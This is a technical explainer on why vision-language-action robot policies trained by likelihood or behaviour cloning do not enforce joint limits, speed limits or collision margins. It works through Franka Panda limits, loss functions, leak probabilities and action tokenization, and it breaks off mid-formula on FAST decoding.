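# Why likelihood-trained robot action models do not enforce joint limits and collision margins

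## What is a robot action model, and which physical limits apply to it?

A robot action model is a learned policy, a neural network that takes a robot's sensor readings, usually with an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs a series of commands for the robot. Most current models start from a pretrained vision-language model, a network that already relates images to text, and are called vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers train them largely by imitation. A person steers the robot through tasks by remote control to create a dataset of recordings, and likelihood training then adjusts the network until the recorded motions become probable outputs.

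A conventional motion planner uses an explicit model of the arm and the obstacles around it, and rejects any path on which they collide. Wei, Wu and Haghbayan (2026), in *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?*, observe that the usual VLA pipeline has no equivalent check. The model is trained to match demonstrated actions, so it has to learn the geometry indirectly, from the examples. Which physical limits go unchecked depends on the form of the command and on the arm that receives it.

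### From camera image to motor torque

One example is π0.7, a general-purpose VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes several camera images, the robot's current joint angles and a prompt as input (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). A backbone of 4 billion parameters turns these into an internal representation, and a smaller network of 860 million parameters, generally called an action head, turns the representation into commands. The action head produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. The robot often executes only the beginning of the chunk before the model predicts again from new images.

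The model's head outputs scaled numbers, which software converts to physical quantities before the robot moves. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with 552 billion parameters, predicts chunks of 16 steps on the simulated benchmark LIBERO, in units scaled by the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. The scale therefore reflects how the demonstrators moved the arm rather than the arm's mechanical range.

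*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. Many chunks contain offsets, and software must add each one either to the robot's state at the start of the chunk or to the step before it. With step-by-step addition, the worst-case error over a chunk of k steps grows by a factor of about (2k + 1)/π, or roughly ten for 16 steps. If the resulting targets are joint angles, they go straight to the joint controller. If they are gripper poses (positions and orientations), an inverse kinematics solver must first find joint angles that put the gripper there.

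The joint controller then computes motor torques, and it runs faster than the model. In the simulation toolkit robosuite, according to robosuite's *Composite Controllers*, the policy supplies a new target at, for example, 20 or 30 Hz, and the controller runs several times on each one. For a target angle q_d the torque is

τ = Λ [k_p (q_d − q) − k_d q̇],

where q is the present angle, q̇ the joint velocity, Λ the arm's inertia matrix, and k_p and k_d fixed gains for stiffness and damping. A target far from the present angle means a hard shove. Some controllers cut the result off at the motor's maximum, as the one in BEHAVIOR's *osc controller* does. That keeps the torque legal, but the arm may then no longer follow the motion that the model put out.

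### What each kind of command leaves open

A joint position command gives a target angle for every joint, which a programmer can compare directly with the joint limits. The command does not specify each joint's speed, acceleration or torque on the way to the target. These depend on the distance to the target, the controller's gains and the gripper's load.

A joint velocity command instead specifies how fast the joint should turn. In robosuite, the torque for this command is k_p (q̇_d − q̇), which does not include the joint angle. The angle depends on where the joint started and how far it has turned since, so a command of 0.5 rad/s is harmless in the middle of the range but drives the joint into its stop if it continues long enough. The command does not specify acceleration or torque either.

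An action can also be a small change in the gripper's pose. In *PhysVLA*, Chandra, Damodaran and Wang (2026) treat a seven-number command as standard: three numbers for displacement, three for rotation and one to open or close the gripper. None of these numbers describes a joint. An arm with seven joints has one more than a pose requires, so many sets of joint angles fit the same pose, and the solver or controller determines which one the arm adopts. Chandra and colleagues note that the policy itself does not check the proposed action against the joint state.

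Simulators often cap the size of a single step. An example configuration in robosuite's documentation clips each input to between −1 and 1 and scales it to a displacement of at most 0.05 m. But twenty steps of the maximum size in one direction add up to a metre, which is farther than a Franka Panda, a common research arm, can reach.

Researchers choose among these formats by how often the robot completes its task. Feng and colleagues ran more than 13,000 trials on real robots and found that offsets consistently beat absolute targets, while joint commands did better with plenty of data and gripper commands did better in transfer to other robots. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) reports similar results, with average success rates of 55.0% for relative joint commands, 33.7% for absolute joint commands, and 56.0% for gripper commands. Offsets are awkward to check against joint limits,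 because whether a change of +0.05 rad is allowed depends on the joint's current position.

### A two-joint arm

An arm that moves in a plane, with two links of 0.4 m each, is enough to show the geometry. Let q₁ be the angle of the inner link from the horizontal and q₂ the bend at the elbow. The gripper's position is then

x = 0.4 cos q₁ + 0.4 cos(q₁ + q₂)
y = 0.4 sin q₁ + 0.4 sin(q₁ + q₂).

This is forward kinematics, which gives exactly one gripper position for each set of joint angles. Inverse kinematics finds joint angles that put the gripper at a given position, and may have several solutions or none. To put the gripper at (0.4, 0.4), the elbow angle must satisfy cos q₂ = 0. One solution is q₁ = 0° and q₂ = 90°, with the elbow low, at (0.4, 0). The other is q₁ = 90° and q₂ = −90°, with the elbow high, at (0, 0.4).

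Suppose a post with a 5 cm radius stands at (0.2, 0.1) and the links are thin lines. The clearance, which is the shortest distance between the robot's body and an obstacle, is 5 cm with the elbow low, measured from the inner link to the post's surface. With the elbow high, it is 15 cm. The gripper is in the same place in both postures, so a command that fixes only the gripper's position does not fix the clearance. If the operator requires at least 8 cm of clearance and the elbow joint cannot bend past −60°, the low elbow violates the margin and the high elbow violates the joint limit. No allowed posture then reaches the target, even though it is well within the arm's reach.

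Roboticists draw such situations in configuration space, the space of all joint angles. For this arm, it is a plane with axes q₁ and q₂, and each point represents a posture of the whole arm. The joint limits form a rectangle. The inner link would hit the post at any q₁ between about 14° and 39°, regardless of the elbow angle, so that whole band is forbidden. Collisions between the outer link and the post exclude an additional curved region. A motion is a path through the plane, and it is collision-free only if the whole path stays outside the forbidden regions.

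The joint speed needed for a given gripper speed also depends on the arm's pose. To pull the gripper straight towards the base at 0.1 m/s, the elbow must turn at 0.1/(0.4 sin(q₂/2)) rad/s. This is 0.35 rad/s at a bend of 90°, but 5.7 rad/s at 5°, when the arm is almost straight, which is more than twice the speed limit of any Panda joint. Feng and colleagues list such singularities, where the inverse calculation breaks down numerically, among the drawbacks of gripper commands.

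### The limits, in symbols and on a Franka Panda

For each joint, and at every moment:

- position: q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max
- velocity: |q̇| ≤ q̇_max
- acceleration: |q̈| ≤ q̈_max
- torque: |τ| ≤ τ_max

And for the arm as a whole:

- clearance: d(q) ≥ d_min

Here d(q) is the clearance in posture q, and d_min is the collision margin, the smallest clearance the operator permits. Wei and colleagues use a signed distance, which is positive when there is a gap, zero at contact, and negative when the robot's body and the obstacle overlap. They approximate it by taking a few points along the arm, measuring the distance from each to a box around the obstacle, and subtracting a radius for the thickness of the link.

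Franka Emika's *Robot and interface specifications* gives these values for the seven-joint Panda. The values in degrees match the maker's datasheet (Franka Emika, 2019), which also lists a 3 kg payload and an 855 mm reach.

| Joint | q_min (rad) | q_max (rad) | Range (degrees) | Velocity (rad/s) | Acceleration (rad/s²) | Torque (Nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.8973 | 2.8973 | −166 to 166 | 2.175 | 15 | 87 |
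| 2 | −1.7628 | 1.7628 | −101 to 101 | 2.175 | 7.5 | 87 |
| 3 | −2.8973 | 2.8973 | −166 to 166 | 2.175 | 10 | 87 |
| 4 | −3.0718 | −0.0698 | −176 to −4 | 2.175 | 12.5 | 87 |
| 5 | −2.8973 | 2.8973 | −166 to 166 | 2.61 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | −0.0175 | 3.7525 | −1 to 215 | 2.61 | 20 | 12 |
| 7 | −2.8973 | 2.8973 | −166 to 166 | 2.61 | 20 | 12 |

Joint 4's range does not include zero, so the command "all joints to 0" violates this arm's limits. Franka Emika requires commands to stay within limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and a command that breaks one of these limits aborts the motion. It only recommends staying within the limit on the size of the torque.

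These numbers apply only to the Panda. On its successor, the Franka Research 3, joint 6 has a lower limit of 0.4398 rad, according to Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, so the Panda can move that joint through 0.2 rad but the Research 3 cannot. Published values can also differ for the same arm. For joint 1 of the Research 3, the older Franka page lists a maximum of 2.7437 rad and the newer one lists 2.9007. No manufacturer's table can supply d(q), because it depends on what is around the robot at the time.

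### Hard constraints and the safe action set

All of these are hard constraints, which must hold at every moment, and a good average does not make up for a violation. A soft constraint is a penalty that an optimiser may trade against other objectives. The same physical requirement can take either form. Wei and colleagues want their arm to keep its distance throughout a motion, but in training they add a weighted penalty for coming too close. A small intrusion can then lower the total loss if it brings the prediction nearer to the demonstration.

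Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, state the hard version as a set. Let f(s, a) equal 1 if executing action a from state s respects every physical and environmental constraint, and 0 if it does not. The safe action set is

A_safe(s) = { a : f(s, a) = 1 }.

Soh and Lim call an action outside this set an action hallucination. The set depends on the state. For joint 1 of the Panda, a step of +0.05 rad is in the set at an angle of 0, assuming nothing is in the way, but not at 2.87 rad, where it would exceed the joint limit. For a chunk of actions, Soh and Lim test every intermediate state as well as the last. *X-Safe* (2026), which describes a safeguard for robot arms, uses a narrower definition that tests only whether the state after a step is in collision. The two definitions nearly agree for short steps, but during a long step an arm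 could pass through a thin obstacle and still satisfy the narrower test. *X-Safe* also aims for a small probability of violation and does not guarantee that there will be none.

A condition that holds at the start and that no permitted step can break is an invariant. This asks for more than legality now. Suppose joint 1 of the Panda is turning towards its stop at its full 2.175 rad/s. Braking at the full 15 rad/s², it still travels 2.175²/(2 × 15) ≈ 0.158 rad, about 9°. At 5° from the stop the angle is legal, and no legal command can keep it so. To turn the joint limit into an invariant, one has to bound position and velocity together:

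q + q̇²/(2 q̈_max) ≤ q_max for a joint moving towards its upper limit.

Franka Robotics publishes a more cautious rule of this kind for the Research 3, lowering a joint's speed limit as it nears its stop. Joint 1 may approach its stop at about 0.44 rad/s when it is 0.1 rad away, compared with 2.62 rad/s when it is far from the stop.

### Three ways to train the action head

Token models turn commands into discrete symbols and predict them one after another, as a language model predicts words. A recent example is G0.5, an autoregressive model of August 2026 that *Magic-W0* (2026) cites. Diffusion and flow-matching models start from random noise and refine it over several steps into a chunk of continuous commands. π0.7 and ScaleVLA use flow matching, while *X-DiffVLA* (2026) uses diffusion. Latent-code models represent behaviour as a compact internal code, which a decoder turns into commands.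 Examples are Being-H0.7 (May 2026), a latent world-action model, and Motus, which *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) cites.

These three families overlap. Soh and Lim treat a flow model's input noise as a latent code, and π0.7 trains its backbone on action tokens and its action head by flow matching. Some heads instead regress the command directly, but *X-DiffVLA* notes that they may average different demonstrations into a command the robot cannot physically execute. The field is now moving mostly toward diffusion and flow. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) associates tokens with early VLAs and continuous generators with more recent ones. Ai and colleagues write π0.7's training objective as an approximate log-likelihood of the demonstrated chunk, given the observations and the prompt.

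## What does likelihood training reward, and why is the limit missing?

Each recording pairs an observation o with the action a that a demonstrator took. A model with weights θ assigns that action a probability π_θ(a | o), or a probability density if actions are continuous. Likelihood training, which the imitation literature calls behaviour cloning, minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all recorded steps:

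L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ).

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that minimising this sum amounts to maximum likelihood estimation over whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities of the robot and its surroundings. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so they only add a constant to the loss. The physics of hitting a joint stop or a table edge therefore affects the optimisation only through the recordings.

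### Squared error and denoising error

Token models minimise L directly. Continuous heads need an assumption about how the recorded actions scatter. If a head outputs a single value â, and the recorded values scatter around it in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, then

−log π_θ(a | o) = (a − â)²/(2σ²) + constant,

and the weights with the smallest squared error are also the ones with the highest likelihood.

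A diffusion model's exact likelihood is an integral over every possible series of denoising steps, which is too expensive to compute. Its objective comes instead from the evidence lower bound, a quantity that cannot exceed the log-likelihood:

log π_θ(a | o) ≥ E_q[ log p_θ(a, a¹, …, a^K | o) − log q(a¹, …, a^K | a) ].

Here q is a fixed process that adds noise to the demonstrated action in K stages, and p_θ is the model's reverse process. With Gaussian noise, the bound reduces to a sum of squared errors, one per noise level, plus constants. Each error's weight depends only on the noise level.

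Wei and colleagues train their baseline on a simplified version of this. They mix a demonstrated chunk a⁰ with random noise ε to get aᵏ = √ᾱₖ a⁰ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε, where ᾱₖ shrinks as the noise level k rises. The network F_θ is trained to recover the clean chunk, and the loss is the average of ‖a⁰ − F_θ(aᵏ, o, k)‖², with equal weight on every noise level. Flow matching also minimizes a squared error, between the direction the network moves a noisy chunk and the direction that leads to the demonstrated one. Latent-code models that use the evidence lower bound minimize the error in reconstructing the action plus a penalty on the code.

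None of these losses requires q_max or d(q). For the same recording, a target of 0.2 rad for joint 6 has the same loss on both the Panda, which allows that angle, and the Research 3, which does not. Wei and colleagues store a box around the obstacle with every training sample, but only their clearance penalty uses it, and the baseline has no such penalty.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the same omission across the field in *SafeVLA-Bench*, a benchmark that scores ordinary simulator runs for safety. The policies they evaluate minimise action error or endpoint error, and nothing penalises excessive contact force or knocking aside a bystander object on the way. The researchers say this mechanism is consistent with their results but do not claim to have isolated it.

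### One centimetre up or down

Suppose a demonstrator keeps the gripper 0.5 cm above a table, and two models each miss that height by 1 cm. One predicts 1.5 cm and passes over the table, while the other predicts −0.5 cm and drives the gripper into it. Both have a squared error of 1 cm². A third model predicts −0.4 cm and also hits the table, but its squared error is 0.81 cm², lower than that of the model that passes over the table.

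The same thing happens at a joint limit. If the demonstrator moved joint 1 of the Panda to 2.88 rad, predictions of 2.86 and 2.90 rad get the same training loss, although 2.90 exceeds the joint's limit of 2.8973 rad.

Demonstrations that stay well clear of obstacles leave room for errors of this size. In the dataset that Wei and colleagues built with a motion planner, the smallest clearance in an episode averaged 6.57 cm, and at that distance a 1 cm error does no harm. But 6.5% of the episodes came within 2 cm of the obstacle, and many tasks, such as picking a flat object off a table, require the gripper to come close to a surface.

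Averaging the loss over a chunk also hides whether the error is concentrated in one step or spread across many. In these 64-step chunks, a 1 cm error at one step adds as much to the loss as a 0.125 cm error at every step, since 64 × 0.125² = 1. If the gap under the gripper is 0.5 cm, a 1 cm downward error at a single step causes a collision, while a steady 0.125 cm error does not.

### A small leak over 500 steps

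A model that outputs a distribution can fit the recorded actions almost perfectly and still put a little probability on forbidden ones. Imagine that demonstrators never take a forbidden action, and that a model copies their distribution exactly, except that it moves 1% of its probability to forbidden actions. Every recorded action then has 0.99 times its former probability, and the average loss rises by

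−log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats per step

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. This loss is very small, about the same as when a Gaussian head estimates the spread of a single coordinate 11% too wide.

Now let the robot run. If every step is an independent draw, the probability of at least one forbidden action in 500 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

At 20 commands per second, a robot executes 500 steps in 25 seconds. If the model gives forbidden actions a total probability of 0.01% at each step, this adds only 0.0001 nats per step to the loss, but the probability of at least one violation over the 500 steps is 4.9%. To get that below 1%, the probability of a forbidden action at each step has to fall to about 1 in 50,000.

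In practice the steps are correlated, which can change these figures a lot. A model that executes 16-step chunks whole makes only about 31 draws in 500 steps. If 1% of those chunks are forbidden from beginning to end, the probability of a violation falls to about 27%. It would fall to 1% if one hidden cause, such as a shifted camera, made either all or none of an episode's steps forbidden. The expected number of forbidden steps per episode is five in all of these cases, and correlation determines whether they are spread across nearly every episode or concentrated in a few. For the smaller leak, the probability cannot exceed 500 × 0.01% = 5% under any correlation, so the 4.9% is already close to the worst case.

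Violations in simulation can be brief or lasting. In each episode with excessive contact force, Fan and colleagues measured the longest continuous stretch of it. The median was one control step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365, a simulated set of kitchen tasks. Excessive tilt of a held object lasted much longer, with medians between 24 and 57 steps.

The penalty for a leak is so small because the loss averages over the demonstrators' actions. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) writes behaviour cloning as the minimisation of a forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

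KL(p ‖ π_θ) = E_p[ log p(a | o) − log π_θ(a | o) ],

where p is the demonstrators' distribution. Forbidden actions never occur under p, so they matter only through the probability they take away from the recorded ones. The reverse divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ p), averages over the model's own actions instead. It is infinite as soon as the model puts any probability where the demonstrators put none.

That is an argument for training on the reverse divergence. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) predicts that the resulting policy will be safer because it avoids situations very different from the demonstrations. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) reports that it imitates more reliably when demonstrators solve a task in several ways. But the reverse divergence cannot be computed from recordings alone.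 It requires an estimate of how likely the demonstrators were to take a given action, even one that none of them took, and such methods usually train a second network to provide this estimate. Even with an exact estimate, training would penalise every departure from the demonstrations, including those that respect the joint limits and collision margins.

### Safe demonstrations fit many different limits

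A model cannot determine a joint's limit from demonstrations that stay short of it. If the highest recorded angle is 2.1 rad, the recordings fit a stop at 2.1 rad, at 2.5 rad, or at the Panda's actual 2.8973 rad. More recordings of the same tasks do not help if none of them moves the joint further.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, divide the space of interest into cells and look for a way to mark each cell 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe) that is consistent with the data. A safe demonstration forces every cell on its path to 0 and leaves the others undetermined. If there are ten cells and the demonstrations visit six, each of the other four can be 0 or 1, so 2⁴ = 16 markings fit. These range from marking all four unvisited cells safe to marking all four unsafe.

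To narrow this down, Chou and colleagues assume they know the robot's dynamics and the cost function that the demonstrator was minimising, such as path length, neither of which is available in likelihood training. When the demonstrator takes a detour, any lower-cost path to the same goal must break some limit, or the demonstrator would have taken it. Their method samples these lower-cost paths and requires each to contain at least one unsafe cell. Even with the extra information, it recovers only part of the unsafe region.

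Later work refined the method but did not remove the ambiguity. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, still describe the recovery problem as ill-posed and apply their version to a seven-joint arm, among other systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) counts a state as guaranteed safe or unsafe only if it is so under every limit that fits the demonstrations.

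Nobody knows what a person steering a robot by remote control is trying to minimize. The operator might take a wide detour because of an obstacle, a poor camera view or habit.

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physically Viable World Models* that models that predict future camera images have a similar problem. In one of their simulated tests, a Panda robot arm repeats the same push against a freestanding wall while they vary the contact height or the floor's friction. The wall may slide or tip over, and the friction is not visible in the image. They trace such failures to the training objective, since the same observations fit several physical systems that react differently to a push. Full access to the physical state, varied interventions or strong prior knowledge could identify the right system, so they do not claim that physics is unlearnable.

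Labelled violations would show the boundary more directly, but demonstration datasets tend not to include them. The review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a policy trained mainly on successful demonstrations may never learn to stop, to recover from a failure or to avoid a latent physical risk. It also notes that the relevant failures are rare, and costly or unsafe to collect on real hardware.

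Safety labels are easier to produce in simulation. The *MANIGUARD* (2026) pipeline attaches one to every step of a trajectory. However, its released collection of 8,000 episodes contains only successful and safe demonstrations, so a model trained on it still gets no examples of unsafe behaviour. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) generated 5,000 simulated trajectories, 88.6% of which contain at least one violation, and used them to test whether vision-language models can recognise unsafe states. A likelihood loss could not use such trajectories as they are, because it would raise the probability of the violations too.

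### The case for unlimited data

With enough data and a flexible enough model, however, the fitted distribution matches the demonstrators' own. Competent demonstrators do not drive arms into tables, and the model puts no probability on anything they would never do, so it does not need an explicit limit. The choice of divergence also stops mattering. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* points out that all divergences have the same optimum when an exact match is possible.

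Foster and colleagues prove a result that makes this precise. Let Π be the set of policies the model can represent, and assume that it is finite and contains the demonstrator's policy. After n demonstrated trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²_H(P̂, P*) = ∫ (√dP̂ − √dP*)² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

P̂ and P* are the distributions of whole trajectories under the model and the demonstrator, and D²_H is the squared Hellinger distance between them, which is zero when they coincide. If the demonstrator never breaks a limit, P* is zero on every violating trajectory, so those trajectories contribute the model's probability of a violation to the integral that defines D²_H. The probability of a violation anywhere in an episode is therefore at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, regardless of the episode's length.

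This partly addresses the problem identified in the leak calculation. A loss of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 5 nats over 500 steps, and with enough complete trajectories the optimiser will find a policy without that loss. With a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, about 3,400 demonstrations reduce the bound to 1%.

For a large network, though, the bound gives no useful assurance. The action head of π0.7 has 860 million weights. At 16 bits each, log |Π| is about 9.5 billion, and the bound would require about two trillion demonstrations for the same 1%. This does not mean the model is unsafe, because networks usually learn from far less data than a count of their possible settings suggests. Foster and colleagues also ran experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the gap to the demonstrator did not grow with the length of the episode. They measured that gap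 in reward rather than by counting violations.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real datasets are finite and contain few dangerous situations. A hazard that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has an 89% chance of being absent from a dataset of 120 episodes. Tabbara and colleagues give this as a reason cloned VLAs may not learn safe behaviour that nobody states explicitly.

Much larger datasets have not eliminated the problem. Fan and colleagues tested nine models on RoboCasa-365, including Xiaomi-Robotics-1, whose developers report a dataset of over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. It completed 81.9% of its trials, the highest rate of the nine, but met all the applicable safety conditions in 50.1%, which ranked sixth. Those conditions cover more than joint torque and self-collision. For example, a robot also breaks one if it moves a bystander object by more than 5 mm. The result does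 not refute the infinite-data argument. On one of the kitchen tasks, every successful run of every model broke a condition, so the way the task was set up may be part of the cause.

More data does not remove the error caused by fitting a smooth density to behavior with a hard limit. Suppose demonstrators hold the gripper anywhere from 0 to 2 cm above the table, with every height equally likely, and we fit a Gaussian to infinitely many recordings. The best fit has a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.58 cm, and it puts 4.2% of its probability below the table surface. The demonstrators' distribution stops abruptly at the table and no Gaussian does, so the assumption that Π contains their policy is false. More flexible heads can fit a sharper edge, but a smooth density that falls off steeply still leaves some probability below the table.

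The theorem also assumes that the robot meets the same kinds of situations as the demonstrators. Wei and colleagues tested their baseline, trained on 40 episodes, with the obstacle in new places. The arm hit the obstacle or came within 2 cm of it in 29.5% of runs when they shifted it by up to 10 cm, and in 46.0% when they moved it somewhere substantially different but still in the way. In the full set of 120 demonstrations, the figure was 6.5%. So this model did not reproduce its demonstrators' caution even near the training scenes. A robot's own small errors can also carry it to states that no demonstrator visited.

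Finally, the demonstrations themselves may break the limits. In 31.71% of the episodes in the same dataset, the arm passes within 5 cm of the obstacle. If an operator sets the collision margin at 5 cm, a model that copied this dataset perfectly would violate the margin in almost a third of its runs.

People who steer robots by hand also cause damage without noticing it. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that gives the robot and each object a health score from 100 down to 0, and lowers it when, for instance, a contact force exceeds what the part can bear. When the people collecting demonstrations could see this damage live, their demonstrations became significantly safer on several tasks.

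A large dataset does not reliably average out a demonstrator's occasional lapses. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a demonstrator who follows a good policy but errs at random with a fixed probability at each step. Training on such recordings is only guaranteed to approach the erring demonstrator. Once the demonstrator makes more than about one error per episode, matching the good policy requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with episode length, even if the learner knows how often and in what way the errors occur. The numbers from the leak calculation help illustrate why: at one error per 100 steps, only about one 500-step demonstration in 150 is free of errors.

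The data requirement grows much more slowly if the learner can act for itself and ask the demonstrator, who still makes mistakes, what to do in the states it reaches. Sriraman and colleagues tested their theory on modular addition and on a language model doing school mathematics, not on robots. Their main model also assumes that errors are random. If a teleoperator cuts the same corner too closely every time, the error is harder for the learner to overcome, because the recordings contain no other version of the motion to learn from.

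## Why does choosing legal action tokens not keep the arm within its limits?

A token model can output only commands from a fixed list. But developers derive that list from recorded motions, and whether a command is safe depends on where the arm is when the robot executes it. A series of ordinary commands can therefore move a joint past its limit.

### From a recorded motion to a token and back

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) trained vision-language models to write robot commands as text. Each command consists of the usual seven numbers for the gripper, plus a code that ends the episode. The researchers divided the range of each continuous number into 256 equal bins and used the bin numbers as the text, so a command might read "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". One of their two base models already had a token for every integer up to 1,000. In the other, they reassigned the 256 least used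 tokens to represent the bins.

*OpenVLA* (2024), an open model with 7 billion parameters, uses the same scheme, but its bins span only the 1st to the 99th percentile of the recorded values. RT-2's bins span the smallest to the largest, so a single outlier can widen them. If nearly all displacements lie within ±2 cm and a tracking glitch adds one of 20 cm, RT-2's bins widen from 0.16 mm to 0.86 mm, and the available actions now include a 20 cm jump.

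To turn a token back into a command, software takes the centre of its bin and rescales it. PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer* reproduces OpenVLA's version, in which 256 evenly spaced edges between −1 and 1 enclose 255 bins. A bin with centre c becomes

a = a₁ + (c + 1)(a₉₉ − a₁)/2,

where a₁ and a₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles. The arm's joint limits do not appear in this formula.

RT-2 and OpenVLA command the gripper, but the same arithmetic applies to joint offsets. If the percentiles are −0.06 and +0.06 rad, each bin is 0.00047 rad wide, and a recorded step of 0.05 rad is decoded as 0.0499 rad.

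### What the range guarantees

Every bin number decodes to a command inside the range, which protects against extreme single commands. In the example, no token can move the joint's target by more than 0.0598 rad in one step. A network that outputs numbers directly has no such bound unless its developers add one.

The bound applies to each dimension separately. If the gripper may move up to 2 cm along each of three axes, it may also move 3.5 cm diagonally, even if no demonstrator ever moved it that far. The range also cuts off the fastest recorded motions. PyTorch's *UniformActionTokenizer*, a general version of the scheme, clamps values outside the range to the nearest end. If the fastest 1% included quick retreats from an obstacle, the robot can't retreat as quickly as the demonstrator did.

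The guarantee is stronger when tokens stand for absolute joint angles. If the percentiles lie within the joint limits, every decoded target does too. But this doesn't limit speed or ensure clearance. One token may set a target of −2 rad and the next +2 rad, which would require 80 rad/s at 20 commands per second. Developers also have a reason to avoid absolute angles, since Feng and colleagues found that robots completed tasks more reliably with offsets.

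### Two legal steps past the limit

Joint 1 of the Panda is at 2.80 rad, and its upper limit is 2.8973 rad. The model outputs the token for +0.05 rad, which takes the joint to 2.85 rad. When it outputs the same token again, the target becomes 2.90 rad, which is 0.0027 rad past the limit. (Rounding to the bin centre gives 2.8998 rad, which is still past the limit.) If the joint had started at 2.70 rad, the same two tokens would have taken it to 2.80 rad, which is within the limit.

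An action token sets the size of a step but not the angle the step starts from. Limiting every step to δ therefore guarantees only that the joint's target moves no more than nδ in n steps, not that it stays within the joint's limits.

These commands are ordinary. At 15 per second, steps of 0.05 rad amount to 0.75 rad/s, about a third of the joint's speed limit. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a Franka arm that predicts 15 joint velocity commands at once. The robot executes 8 or 15 of them before the next prediction, so both steps could fall between two observations. The Panda's own controller would abort the motion at its limit, but that check is separate from the choice of tokens.

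A network could in principle learn to output smaller steps near the limit. But RT-2 and OpenVLA receive only a camera image and the instruction, so they would have to estimate the joint angle from the image. Pertsch and colleagues also supply the robot's state as text, with each value sorted into one of 256 bins. If those bins covered joint 1's whole range, each would be 0.023 rad wide, more than eight times the overshoot in the example.

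### The same thing with gripper commands

Suppose the elbow of the two-joint arm with 0.4 m links can bend no further than 150°. When the gripper is 24 cm from the base, the elbow is bent by 145.1°. A token that moves the gripper 2 cm towards the base increases the bend to 148.1°. The same token again brings the gripper to 20 cm, which requires a bend of 151.0° and breaks the limit. If the gripper started 60 cm from the base, the same two tokens would bend the elbow from 83° to 91°, which is well within the limit.

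On a seven-joint arm, whether the joints stay within their limits also depends on which posture the inverse kinematics solver picks for the new pose. A solver that accounts for the limits can choose a posture well within them or reject the step. The solver then enforces the limits, and a different solver used with the same model might not.

### Near misses and far misses

For tokens, the likelihood loss is called cross-entropy. It depends only on the probability the model assigned to the recorded bin, not on how the model spread the remaining probability over the other bins.

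Suppose the recorded step is 0 rad and two models each give that bin a probability of 60%. The first model puts the remaining 40% on the neighbouring bin, 0.0005 rad away, while the second puts it on the end bin, 0.0598 rad away. Both models have a loss of 0.51 nats. A squared-error loss would at least penalise the larger error more.

Networks usually learn that neighbouring bins are similar, because operators never repeat a motion exactly and the values recorded in similar scenes fall into adjacent bins. Predictions far from the recorded value are therefore probably rarer than one would expect from the loss alone. Some researchers encode the order of the bins explicitly. *ActionPiece* (2026), for example, supervises its tokenizer so that neighbouring tokens represent neighbouring actions.

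Token accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the errors. OpenVLA's developers found that performance on real robots kept improving until training accuracy passed 95%. If errors were independent across the seven tokens of a command, about 30% of commands would still have at least one wrong token at 95% accuracy, and the accuracy figure does not show how far off those tokens are. In *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026), a fine-tuned OpenVLA predicted the exact bin slightly less often than the original but came within five bins significantly more often.

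The loss is also computed only on the tokens, and no token represents where the joints are after the robot has moved. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, contrast this with language models, where the new text is fully known once the model appends a word. A robot's next state depends on the world as well as the command, so the same observations and commands can lead to different states with different collision geometry.

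### One coefficient changes the whole chunk

Bins become impractical at high control rates. Two arms with 14 action dimensions in total, controlled at 50 Hz, need 700 tokens per second of motion. Successive tokens are nearly identical, so a model can reach a low loss by copying the last one. Pertsch and colleagues designed the FAST tokenizer to remove this redundancy, and it reduces the 700 tokens to about 53.

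FAST rescales each action dimension so that its 1st and 99th percentiles become −1 and 1. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which writes each dimension's curve over the chunk as a sum of a constant and cosine waves of increasing frequency. It multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them to integers, which turns most of them into zeros. It orders the integers from low frequency to high and applies byte-pair encoding, a compression method used in language models, to merge common runs of integers into single tokens.

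Decoding reverses these steps. For a chunk of H commands, command number n (counting from 0) is

xₙ = c₀/√H + √(2/H) Σₖ cₖ cos(πk(2n + 1)/(2H)),

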